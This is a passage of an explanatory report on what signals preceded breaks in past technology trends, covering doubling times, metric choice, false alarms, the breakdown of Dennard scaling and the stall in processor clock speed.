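# What signals preceded the breakdown of past technology trends

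## Technology trends, breaks and the kinds of warning

Many technologies improve at a roughly constant percentage rate for years or decades. The number of transistors (tiny switches) on a computer processor has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year between 1980 and 2013 (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). A measured quantity that behaves like this follows a trend. Chip designers, investors and energy ministries make plans that assume a trend will continue. A break is a lasting change in the rate, whether a slowdown, a stop or an acceleration, and it upsets plans that assumed the old rate.

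Four broken trends often come up in arguments about extrapolation: Dennard scaling (the rule by which smaller transistors also used less power), processor clock speed, aircraft speed, and drug discovery productivity (new medicines per dollar of research). People now ask whether growth in the computing power used for AI will also break. For each past break, it helps to know what an observer could have seen beforehand, how early, and whether the same thing appeared in trends that continued. A signal here is anything observable before a break that bore on whether the trend would continue.

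### Percentage rates and doubling times

A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 41% a year reaches 141 after one year, about 200 after two and about 400 after four. It doubles about every two years, whatever its starting point. For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which gives 7.3 years at 10% and about 23 years at 3%. A price that falls by 10% a year halves in about 6.6 years.

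Published rates for the same trend sometimes differ only because they are calculated differently. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the two-year doubling of chip density as about 35% a year. This is the continuous rate, ln 2 divided by two, which compounds to the 41% a year used above.

People who study trends usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis represent equal multiples. The distance from 100 to 200 is the same as the distance from 1,600 to 3,200, so growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line and a break in the trend appears as a bend. In the table below, one series doubles every two years throughout, while the other doubles every two years until year 6 and every four years after that.

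| Year | Steady series | Series with a break | Doublings, steady | Doublings, with a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 800 | 800 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,131 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 5 | 4 |

On a linear chart, the broken series looks healthy because it gains about 470 in the last two years, more than in any two years before the break. The slope halves at year 6 on a logarithmic plot, where every doubling covers the same height.

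### Regularities, not laws

Many technologies improve exponentially, but at very different rates. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives a range of 3% to 65% a year across the technologies that researchers had measured, which corresponds to doubling times from about 23 years to little more than one. Some technologies have shown no such improvement. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and the cost of American nuclear power has roughly doubled or tripled.

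Farmer and Lafond treat a trend as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of next year's cost equals the logarithm of this year's, plus an average change, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average change (negative for a technology that gets cheaper) and n(t) is the shock. The older approach fits a straight line and treats each year's deviation as noise that doesn't affect later years. In the random walk, each shock permanently shifts the future path, so the range of plausible outcomes widens the further ahead one looks, even if the average rate is known exactly.

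To test this, they forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data up to each date, and compared the forecasts with what followed. The errors were close to the spread the model predicts, once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. The data include several clear breaks, which they did not model separately, but the forecasts were still useful. This is decent evidence for starting from the assumption that a trend will continue. It is weaker evidence about any single technology, since many of the records have only 15 or 20 data points.

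The trend lines for chips are so straight partly because people worked to keep them that way. The lithography specialist Chris Mack argued in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that Gordon Moore's 1965 observation, now known as Moore's law, became a target. Companies worked hard to meet it because they feared falling behind competitors who would. Such a trend lasts only as long as someone keeps paying for it and it remains physically possible.

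### The metric decides whether a trend broke

The headline metric is the quantity people quote for a technology, such as gigahertz for a processor or top speed for an aircraft. Whether and when a technology's trend broke can depend on which reasonable metric is used.

The date of a break can depend on the measure used, as it does for aircraft speed. The official speed record for crewed jets rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, but then only to 3,530 km/h in 1976, where it still stands. Airliners have cruised at roughly 900 km/h since the first large jets of around 1960, with exceptions such as the supersonic Concorde. The break therefore appears at least five years later in the speed record than in airliner speeds.

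Whether the processor trend broke depends on which metric is used, clock frequency or transistor count. *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, shows that clock frequency stagnated from about 2000 while transistor counts kept growing. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors at its launch in 2000, and later versions reached 3.8 gigahertz. Apple's M3, from 2023, has 25 billion transistors, about 600 times as many, but its top speed of 4.05 gigahertz is about 7% higher. Transistor counts have kept rising since then. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), although it is a graphics processor and so not directly comparable.

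A metric can also jump while the underlying technology improves smoothly. The research group AI Impacts, which collected historical cases of abrupt progress, gives the example of the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Passenger liners got gradually faster for about eighty years, and then in 1919 the first non-stop flight was around four times as fast as the liners' record. Aeroplanes had been improving step by step since 1903, but their speed did not affect this metric until their range reached about 1,600 miles.

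Sometimes a trend keeps its name while its metric changes. Moore's 1965 paper tracked the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. Later writers counted the transistors on memory chips or microprocessors, or spoke of computer performance doubling every eighteen months. Mollick (2006) argued that these revisions, which followed changes in the industry, are a large part of why Moore's law looked so accurate for so long.

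### Output, input and output per unit of input

Analysts also have to choose whether to track what a technology delivers, what people spend to get it, or the ratio of the two. Bloom and colleagues write the growth rate as research productivity times the number of researchers. If the growth rate holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor.

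"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that chip density kept doubling about every two years, but that by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. A log-scale plot of density alone would have shown a straight line, with no sign of the rising research effort.

The three series differ even more in their figures for the whole American economy. From the 1930s to the early 2010s, research effort rose 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) fell by a factor of less than two. Output per unit of research effort fell 41-fold, almost entirely because effort rose. When somebody says that progress in a field has collapsed, it helps to ask whether they mean research effort, its output, or output per unit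 of effort. In AI, the computing power used to train a model is an input, and what the model can do is an output.

### Seven kinds of signal

A known limit is a calculation showing that the current method cannot pass a certain point. A lagging component is a part that stops improving while the headline metric still rises. For example, the supply voltage of chips stopped falling while transistors kept shrinking. A one-off gain is progress from a source that engineers can use only once or a few times. For instance, designers can remove wasted space from a chip only until none is left.

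Rising effort means each step takes more money or people than the last, as when sustaining Moore's law required more and more researchers. A missed schedule means products or successor methods arrive late, or an industry's roadmap lists steps with no known solution.

Demand weakens when buyers or governments stop paying for further gains in the headline metric. The nineteenth-century steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. According to AI Impacts, it apparently never had a full hold and lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

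The last kind of warning, departure from forecast, occurs when new data fall outside the range forecast from the past trend. Detecting it requires a forecast with a range, such as Farmer and Lafond's. It is the only one of the seven kinds that an outsider can detect from the headline series alone, without knowing how the technology works or who pays for it.

An early forecast by Moore illustrates a one-off gain. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the growth in chip complexity from 1959 to 1975, when the number of components doubled every year and so rose by a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to circuit and device "cleverness", which largely meant leaving less unused space between components.

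Intel was then preparing a type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, that packed its parts almost as tightly as possible. Moore thought tighter packing could yield at most another factor of four. He concluded that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His own numbers support this, since a 640-fold increase over sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

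Moore was right about the new rate but wrong about the timing. Charge-coupled memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them, and Mollick reports that the slowdown arrived almost immediately, not over five years as Moore had expected. His warning therefore had almost no lead time (the number of years between a signal becoming public and the break). Even this break depends on the metric, because Mack notes in IEEE Spectrum that microprocessors had been doubling at about the two-year rate since the early 1970s.

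### False alarms and the selection problem

A false alarm is a signal after which the trend continued. Some false alarms have come from known limits. In 1957 physicists published a theory of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and their colleagues took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature. A related material passed 90 kelvin the following year, and by 1988 the record was around 125. Physicists had set the 30-kelvin limit with other materials in mind.

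Missed schedules can also mislead, because one company's delay is weak evidence that a trend is ending if other companies can continue it. In *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp noted that some Intel processors had come out much later than planned. Transistor counts in his chart still stayed on the exponential line because he could plot new chips from AMD and IBM.

Waiting for stronger evidence before acting on a signal reduces false alarms but means missing more breaks. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, examines this trade-off in natural systems and finds that common statistical warnings could be hard to identify reliably even under favourable assumptions.

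A more serious difficulty is that the famous broken trends are famous because they broke. If a historian studies only these and finds the same signal before every break, that signal may be just as common in trends that continued, which the historian hasn't examined.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, demonstrated the effect with simulated animal populations. They held the environment constant, so the minority of populations that collapsed did so by chance. In 266 of these, they checked the period just before the collapse for two standard warning signs, growing variability and growing similarity between successive measurements. Both signs were more common before these collapses than in the simulated populations as a whole, although there was no underlying deterioration.

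Technology trends rarely break by pure chance, so the parallel is loose, but it is still possible to make the same error of confusing the probability of a signal given a break with the probability of a break given the signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of 100 trends break within a decade. A certain signal comes before 18 of the 20 breaks and also appears in 40 of the 80 trends that continue. Someone who studied only the broken trends would find that the signal preceded 90% of breaks. But only 18 of the 58 trends with the signal break, so seeing the signal raises the probability of a break from 20% to 31%.

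Working out the real figures would take a list of trends that weren't chosen because they were dramatic, and such lists are scarce. AI Impacts found at least one fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of its 38 trends, but the group was looking for abrupt progress and relied partly on other people's suggestions of where to find it.

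## Dennard scaling: the voltage that stopped falling

Dennard scaling is a rule for shrinking transistors so that a chip can hold more of them and run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set it out in 1974. The rule works only if engineers lower a chip's operating voltage in step with the size of its transistors, and from about 2001 they could no longer do so. The 1974 paper had already described the physics that stopped them.

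### Supply voltage and threshold voltage

A transistor switches a current that flows from a terminal called the source to one called the drain, through a short strip of silicon called the channel. An electrode, the gate, lies over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. Engineers call this layer the gate oxide because chipmakers made it from silicon dioxide for decades. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and lets current through.

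The supply voltage powers the circuit, and a transistor is fully on when its gate is at that voltage. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which significant current begins to flow. A transistor whose supply voltage is only slightly above its threshold delivers a weak current and switches slowly, so designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to maintain speed.

### The rule of 1974

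Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, divided every dimension of a transistor, including the thickness of the gate oxide, by the same factor κ (the Greek letter kappa). They divided the voltages by κ as well. They also multiplied by κ the concentration of doping atoms, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The rest follows step by step:

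1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by κ, so the field stays the same and charges move at the same speed.
2. The current I falls by κ, because the channel is κ times narrower and carries the same charge per unit of area.
3. The capacitance C, the charge that the gate stores per volt, is proportional to area divided by oxide thickness. Area falls by κ² and thickness by κ, so capacitance falls by κ.
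4. The delay of a circuit is the time the current needs to move the stored charge, CV/I. This changes by (1/κ)(1/κ)/(1/κ) = 1/κ, so the circuit is κ times faster.
5. The power of a circuit is VI, which falls by κ².
6. The circuit also takes up κ² less area, so power per unit of area does not change.

To check this, they built transistors for κ = 5, with a channel of about 1 micrometre instead of 5 and an oxide of 20 nanometres instead of 100. After they shrank the voltage and current axes fivefold, the current curves of the two sizes were quite similar. They didn't match perfectly because charges moved about 10% less easily in the more heavily doped silicon.

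The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives power per unit area as the product of gates per unit area, capacitance per gate, clock frequency and the square of the supply voltage. Because voltage is squared, it matters more than any other term. The scaling factor κ was typically 1.4 for one generation of chips, which roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area. The last column of the table shows the same generation with the voltage unchanged.

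| Quantity | Change under the rule | κ = 1.4 | κ = 1.4, same voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, oxide thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Supply voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 | 1 |
| Transistors per area | κ² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | κ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 | 1 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |

A hypothetical chip with 50 million transistors runs at 1 gigahertz and 1.4 volts and uses 40 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same size has 98 million transistors and runs at 1.4 gigahertz. It still uses 40 watts if the voltage falls to 1.0 volt, but it uses 78 watts if the voltage stays at 1.4. If the voltage stays at 1.4 for another generation, the next chip would use 154 watts.

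### Why the threshold could not keep falling

A transistor below its threshold is not completely off. The gate controls an energy barrier between source and drain, and heat gives the electrons in the source a spread of energies, so a few of them always get over. Engineers call this current subthreshold leakage. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, gives it, per unit of transistor width, as

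I_off = I₀ × exp(−V_t / (m × kT/q))

Here V_t is the threshold voltage, I₀ is the current at the threshold, and m is a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 that measures how imperfectly the gate controls the channel. The thermal voltage kT/q is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, divided by the charge of an electron. It is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and 32 at 100 °C, and does not depend on the transistor's size.

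Leakage therefore rises tenfold each time the threshold voltage falls by m × ln 10 × kT/q. With m = 1.3 and at 100 °C, the worst case designers plan for, this is 96 millivolts. Taur's rule of thumb is a tenfold increase for every 0.1 volt reduction.

If designers start from a threshold of 0.50 volts and follow the 1974 rule for three generations, the threshold falls to 0.36, then 0.26, then 0.18 volts. Leakage per unit of width rises by factors of about 30, 12 and 6, or roughly 2,000 in all, while the chip's power budget stays the same.

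Dennard and colleagues had also considered dividing the temperature by κ, but rejected the idea because charges move much more easily in cold silicon, which would upset the rest of the rule. It would also be impractical in an office, since dividing room temperature by 1.4 gives about −59 °C after one generation.

Taur calculated the limit for a chip with 100 million transistors. Each could leak no more than a few hundredths of a microampere on average, or a few amperes in total, so the threshold had to be at least about 0.2 volts. Fast circuits need a threshold below about 0.3 of the supply voltage, so he put the lowest useful supply voltage at around 1 volt.

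This limit is a compromise between leakage and switching power, and designers reach it gradually. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM, treats the supply and threshold voltages as settings to choose so that total power is lowest at a given speed. At the optimum, leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching. Much of the leakage in fast chips was therefore deliberate, because a higher threshold would have required a higher supply voltage and added more power than it saved. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) judged that fast chips reached this optimum at the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance.

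Designers could still use leaky transistors sparingly. *Life Is CMOS*, a 2002 Intel paper by Sery, Borkar and De, describes a circuit that ran 24% faster when every transistor had a low threshold, but leaked about ten times as much. The circuit reached the same speed with low thresholds on only 34% of the total transistor width, along the paths that limited its speed, and leakage then rose about threefold. Techniques like this reduced the drawbacks of a fixed threshold, but they did not let the threshold fall with each generation.

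### Tunnelling through the gate oxide

Under the 1974 rule, the gate oxide also thins by a factor of κ each generation. By Taur's estimate, a transistor with a 100-nanometre channel needs an oxide about 3 nanometres thick, which is only a few layers of atoms. Electrons can cross a layer this thin by quantum tunnelling, even without the energy to climb over the barrier. The tunnelling current grows exponentially as the layer thins, and lowering the voltage reduces it only slightly.

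Taur allowed a leakage of 10 amperes per square centimetre of gate, or about one ampere for a chip with a tenth of a square centimetre of active gate area. At that limit, the thinnest usable oxide was 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres. According to Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, oxide thinning stopped at about 1.2 nanometres in 2003.

Earlier estimates of this limit were less firm. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, an appendix from the later 1990s, used 3.0 nanometres as the tunnelling limit, but added that 1.5 to 2.0 might be acceptable because the current would still be small compared with what a typical circuit draws. The two figures differ only in how much leakage a designer is willing to accept.

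### When the voltage stopped

Chipmakers never followed the 1974 rule closely. Horowitz and colleagues charted microprocessors from the mid-1980s and found that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the 2-micrometre generation of the early 1980s to the 0.5-micrometre generation of the mid-1990s. Companies could keep the voltage constant because they had switched from an older circuit style, nMOS, to CMOS, which draws a large current only while switching. A CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one, and this one-time saving allowed four generations without a cut in voltage.

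From the mid-1990s, voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, with 2.5 volts at 0.25 micrometres and 1.8 volts at 0.18. This lasted until the 130-nanometre generation, after which voltage fell slowly or not at all. In high-performance processors the slowdown came one generation earlier, at 180 nanometres. Sery and colleagues' chart of processor power shows 2 volts at 250 nanometres, 1.7 at 180 and 1.5 at 130, so each step cut the voltage by 12% to 15% instead of the roughly 30% the rule required. At 90 nanometres, 10 volts per micrometre would have meant 0.9 volts, but fast chips ran at 1 to 1.2.

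Power per area was a poor guide to the breakdown in voltage scaling. It rose about thirtyfold over the years Horowitz and colleagues charted, even while voltage roughly followed the scaling rule, mainly because designers raised clock frequency much faster than transistors sped up. The section on processor clock speed covers the rise in frequency.

The date of this break also depends on the measure. The lead times below use 2001, when 130-nanometre production began. A 2026 blog post, Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, uses 2007, when clock frequencies stopped rising. It also fits two lines to the energy a transistor uses each time it switches. This energy fell by about 41% a year on the steeper line and about 20% a year on the shallower one, a slowdown the post attributes to voltage.

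### The warnings, in order

The 1974 paper contains a short passage on the one area where the device "characteristics fail to scale". Dennard and colleagues wrote that anyone designing for room temperature had to accept this. They were mainly worried about memory chips, which store data as small charges that leak away. They did not say when it would matter for processors, and probably nobody could have worked it out. The lowest tolerable threshold voltage depends on how many transistors share the chip's leakage budget. With a tenth as many transistors, each can leak ten times more, and the threshold can be about 0.1 volt lower. Predicting a date would have required forecasting chip size and how much heat buyers would tolerate, decades ahead.

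In *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) laid out a ten-year path from 0.25-micrometre channels at 2.5 volts to channels below 0.1 micrometres at 1 volt. They warned that lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage would substantially raise standby power, forcing designers to give up some performance or change their methods. In their high-speed scenario, power per area rose fourfold. The supply voltage they gave for the end of the decade was close to the level at which voltage stopped falling in fast chips.

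The National Academies appendix reached a similar figure by different reasoning. In principle, a CMOS circuit can work at 50 to 100 millivolts, which would cut the energy of each switch about a thousandfold compared with the 3 volts then common. The appendix ruled this out because the threshold voltage would also have to fall, making leakage unacceptable, and it gave about 1 volt as a good general choice. But it concluded that the wires between transistors would limit performance most, and that transistors could keep shrinking for more than twenty years if inventors kept up their past pace. An attentive reader in the late 1990s would have known about the voltage problem but had good reason to think wires were a bigger one.

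The chip industry then published its own warnings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, had organised a shared roadmap since 1992, and counterparts in Europe and Asia joined in the late 1990s. The roadmap listed what each coming generation of chips would require, up to fifteen years ahead. Red cells in its tables marked requirements that nobody knew how to meet in manufacturing, and the industry called the point where these cells piled up the "Red Brick Wall". Kahng (2002) defined a red brick more bluntly as something that takes billions of dollars of research.

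The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1999) covers both problems. It called tunnelling through the gate oxide "the highest risk problem in the front end", meaning the steps that build the transistors themselves. A replacement for silicon dioxide had to be ready for production by 2004, which the roadmap described as very little time. It also warned that the supply voltage was due to fall sharply while the threshold voltage had to stay nearly constant, which would make it hard to meet the targets for speed, leakage and power together. *IEDM 1999 focused on CMOS solutions* (Burggraaf, 2000) reported that the gate oxide dominated a major device conference held two weeks after the roadmap came out, so the problem was also getting attention outside the roadmap.

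That edition placed the wall at 2005. Two years later, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) moved it to as early as 2003. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, the industry had sped up, and the new edition moved the 100-nanometre generation from 2005 to 2003. Much of the change in the date therefore came from chipmakers approaching the wall faster, not from new discoveries about it.

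| Year | Signal | Kind | Lead time to 2001 (130 nm) | Lead time to 2003 (90 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Subthreshold leakage does not scale | Known limit | 27 years | 29 years |
| 1995 | Lower thresholds raise standby power; ten-year path ends at 1 volt | Known limit | 6 years | 8 years |
| 1999 | No known solutions for the 100 nm generation, due in 2005 | Missed schedule | 2 years | 4 years |
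| 1999 | Processor voltage falls more slowly at 180 nm | Departure from forecast | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2001 | Red Brick Wall moves up to 2003 | Missed schedule | 0 years | 2 years |

The voltage slowdown at 180 nanometres was harder to recognise in 1999 than it is now, because one weak generation could have been a choice by a few designers. By September 2001 it was visible enough that Rusu (2001), in a presentation for Intel, marked two slopes on a chart of supply voltage, about 0.7 and about 0.85 per generation.

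The 1999 edition of the roadmap had the supply voltage falling to 0.3 volts by 2014. The 2001 edition raised this to 0.4 volts by 2016, with 0.7 volts for fast chips in 2007, and its editors cautioned readers against treating red numbers as certain. In July 2005, the same year Horowitz and colleagues reported that voltage had nearly stopped falling, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments told a conference that the new roadmap proposal was "significantly more aggressive" on several key scaling parameters, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). A plan that many companies write together is partly a statement of what they want their suppliers to achieve, so it is a weak forecast even when they know the obstacles.

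### One problem solved, one not

The 2001 roadmap distinguished two groups of requirements but coloured both red. Engineers would eventually meet those in the first group, perhaps late, once somebody found a solution. They would never meet those in the second, either because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end. The gate oxide turned out to belong to the first group and the supply voltage to the second.

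The oxide problem had a possible solution. The layer had to be thin only to give the gate enough capacitance, which is proportional to the material's dielectric constant, k, divided by its thickness. A material with a larger k, called "high-k", can therefore be thicker and still provide the same capacitance, as Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* explains. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* gives six to eight times that for the hafnium compound that chipmakers were thought to be using. At six times, a layer of 7.2 nanometres has the same capacitance as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons can tunnel through it.

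The industry foresaw a possible need for high-k insulators years before they went into production. The 2001 roadmap estimated that low-power chips might need a high-k material by around 2005. In November 2003 Intel announced that it had identified the right insulator, along with metals for a compatible gate, since the usual silicon gate did not suit the new layer (Intel, 2003). In mid-2006 Dennard, Cai and Kumar still wrote that thinning had ended "unless a high-κ solution succeeds", and Keast listed a workable material among the industry's needs. Intel's engineers later described the search for the metals as "full of dead ends" in IEEE Spectrum, and the decision to use the new design in all of the company's next processors as gutsy. Production began in late 2007. Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), in *The High-k Solution*, called the new design the first big redesign of these transistors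 since the late 1960s.

The problem that the 1999 roadmap had identified as the riskiest was solved about three years after its deadline. Oxide thinning did stop, as someone who bet on the Red Brick Wall in 1999 would have expected, but not permanently. Mark Bohr of Intel offered the new transistors as "evidence to the contrary" to anyone who thought Moore's law had ended, which was fair as far as transistor density went.

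In 2001 there was at least a hint that subthreshold leakage would be harder to overcome than the oxide limit. The oxide limit was a property of one material, and engineers can replace a material, much as a new class of ceramics broke physicists' 30-kelvin limit on superconductivity. Subthreshold leakage comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so a new insulator would not remove it. Taur stressed that it follows from thermodynamics and does not depend on channel length or supply voltage. But this difference was only suggestive, because Taur also listed several ways to ease the leakage problem, including chips that run cold and thresholds that change while the chip is working. A reader in 2001 could not be sure that all of them would prove too costly to restore the old trend.

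High-k materials also reduced leakage through the channel. Semiconductor Digest reported Intel's figures for the 2007 generation: more than ten times less leakage through the gate oxide, five times less from source to drain, twice the transistor density, and about 30% less switching power per transistor. The 1974 rule would have cut power per transistor by about half. With density doubled, a 30% cut leaves power per area about 40% higher than before. The threshold voltage did not resume falling with each generation, and the supply voltage of fast chips stayed far above the 0.4 volts that the roadmap had projected for 2016.

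## Processor clock speed: growth that drew on one-off gains

A processor works in step with a regular electrical pulse, and its clock speed is the number of pulses per second. A Carnegie Mellon (1999) lecture put microprocessor speeds at 0.2 to 2 megahertz (million pulses a second) in the 1970s, 2 to 20 in the 1980s and 20 to 600 in the 1990s. Buyers came to treat clock speed as the main measure of a computer. In 2004 Intel, the largest maker of processors for personal computers, cancelled the faster chips it had planned next, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since.

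Once the supply voltage stopped falling, each increase in clock speed required more power than before. That explains much of the break in the trend, but clock speed had also been rising faster than transistor speed because designers were reducing the amount of work a processor did in each cycle. They could do that only until there was very little work left to cut.

### Where the fifty-fold gain came from

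In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Pat Gelsinger, then a vice president at Intel and chief technology officer of its processor group, put the rise in clock speed over the previous decade at 50-fold. He attributed a factor of about 13 to the manufacturing process, which had gone from 1.0 to 0.18 micrometres, and a factor of 4 to design.

Performance (how fast programs ran) rose 75-fold over the same decade, and Gelsinger attributed a factor of 6 to design. Clock speed rose 50-fold, so the work done per cycle can have risen only about 1.5-fold. Most of the designers' contribution to performance therefore came from raising clock speed.

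*The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, a 2002 study by Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues at the University of Texas and Compaq, reports that Intel's clock speeds rose 60-fold over twelve years, with 8-fold from smaller transistors and 7-fold from design. On a logarithmic scale, design supplied nearly half of the growth by these figures, compared with about 35% by Gelsinger's.

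The industry's shared roadmap also attributed about half of the growth in clock speed to shorter cycles. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), clock speed had doubled with each generation of chips, with faster transistors and shorter cycles each contributing a factor of 1.4. Without shorter cycles, a doubling would take two generations.

### Pipelining and the length of a cycle

A processor handles an instruction in steps, such as fetching it, decoding it, carrying it out and storing the result. A pipelined processor has a separate stage of circuitry for each step, so a new instruction can enter while earlier ones are still moving through. Every stage must finish within one clock cycle, so the slowest stage limits the clock speed. Splitting the work into more and shorter stages lets the clock run faster even if the transistors are no better.

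Engineers measure the length of a clock cycle in gate delays. One gate delay is the time an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, takes to drive four copies of itself. This time shrinks along with the transistors, so counting the gate delays in a cycle separates gains from design from gains from manufacturing. In 1990 a gate delay was about 360 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so the 30-nanosecond cycle of a 33-megahertz processor contained about 84 of them. By 2002 a cycle contained 12. A chart by Horowitz and colleagues that starts in the mid-1980s also shows a decline.

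Each further cut in cycle length gains less because part of every cycle is overhead. Circuits called latches must capture the result at the end of each stage, and the clock pulse reaches different parts of the chip at slightly different times. Hrishikesh and colleagues estimate this overhead at 1.8 gate delays per stage, however short the stage is. The table applies their figure to a hypothetical instruction that needs 160 gate delays of work.

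| Stages | Work per stage | Full cycle | Clock speed | Overhead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 17.8 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 20 | 8 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 40 | 4 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 80 | 2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 47% |

Performance improves even less than clock speed. Processors predict which way a program will branch and start work on that path, and a wrong prediction throws away more work in a longer pipeline. When Hrishikesh and colleagues cut the work per stage from 10 gate delays to 6 in one simulation of a simple processor, clock speed rose by about 50%, but performance rose by only 9%.

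They found that ordinary programs ran fastest with a cycle of about 7.8 gate delays, 6 for work and 1.8 for overhead. Shortening the cycle from 12 gate delays to 7.8 would raise clock speed about 1.5-fold, compared with the 7-fold gain that reducing gate delays per cycle had already given. ITRS saw less room for improvement. It put the practical minimum at 14 to 16 gate delays, because a cycle has to be long enough for basic operations such as an addition or a read from the nearest memory. It also gave 6 to 8 gate delays as the shortest cycle for which engineers could generate a clean clock pulse.

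This was a one-off gain, and anyone who counted gate delays could see that it was running out. In June 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues warned in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that clock speed growth would soon have to fall from 50% a year to between 12% and 17%. Assuming 16 gate delays per cycle, they projected about 5 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) for the chips expected in 2014, while the industry's roadmap projected 13.5 gigahertz. Even their lower growth rate turned out to be too high, because they had modelled gates and wires but not limits on chip power.

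### Power once the voltage is fixed

The power formula behind Dennard scaling, written for the switching power of a whole chip, is

P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the total capacitance of its circuits, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the share of the circuits that switch in each cycle. If a chip uses 60 watts at 2 gigahertz, running it at 4 gigahertz with the same voltage takes 120 watts. In practice it would probably need a higher voltage too, since transistors switch faster when driven harder. With 20% more voltage the figure is about 173 watts.

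The problem gets worse with each generation of chips. Each shrink by a factor of 1.4 raises the total capacitance of a chip of the same size about 1.4-fold. The table shows a 60-watt chip over two such generations, assuming the same share of circuits switches in each. According to ITRS, in practice the industry had usually cut voltage to 0.85 of its previous value and doubled the frequency.

| Choice in each generation | Voltage | Frequency | After one generation | After two |
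|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's 1974 rule | ×0.71 | ×1.4 | 60 W | 60 W |
| The industry's habit | ×0.85 | ×2 | 121 W | 246 W |
| Voltage fixed, frequency doubled | ×1 | ×2 | 168 W | 470 W |
| Voltage fixed, frequency fixed | ×1 | ×1 | 84 W | 118 W |

The last row helps explain why clock speed stalled rather than slowing to the 1.4-fold growth per generation that transistors alone could provide. With voltage fixed, adding transistors uses up the power budget even at a constant clock speed.

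Deeper pipelines and other design changes made for speed were the main cause of the thirtyfold rise in power density that Horowitz and colleagues charted. Chips could tolerate the increase while they used only a few watts. In 2001, ITRS calculated that processors built with existing methods would exceed their packaging's power limits by a factor of more than 20 by 2016, the end of the roadmap.

### Two lagging components

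The headline metric was still rising quickly when two other parts of the system had already stalled.

Designers had raised the amount of work a processor did per cycle by adding circuitry to find instructions that could run at the same time, but the returns were shrinking. Fred Pollack of Intel observed in 1999 that a new processor design gave about 1.4 times the performance of the previous one but took up twice the area when both were built in the same manufacturing process. Performance therefore grew roughly as the square root of area, so doubling it took about four times the area. Gelsinger, who applied Pollack's rule to several generations of Intel chips, wrote that designers were "on the wrong side of a square law".

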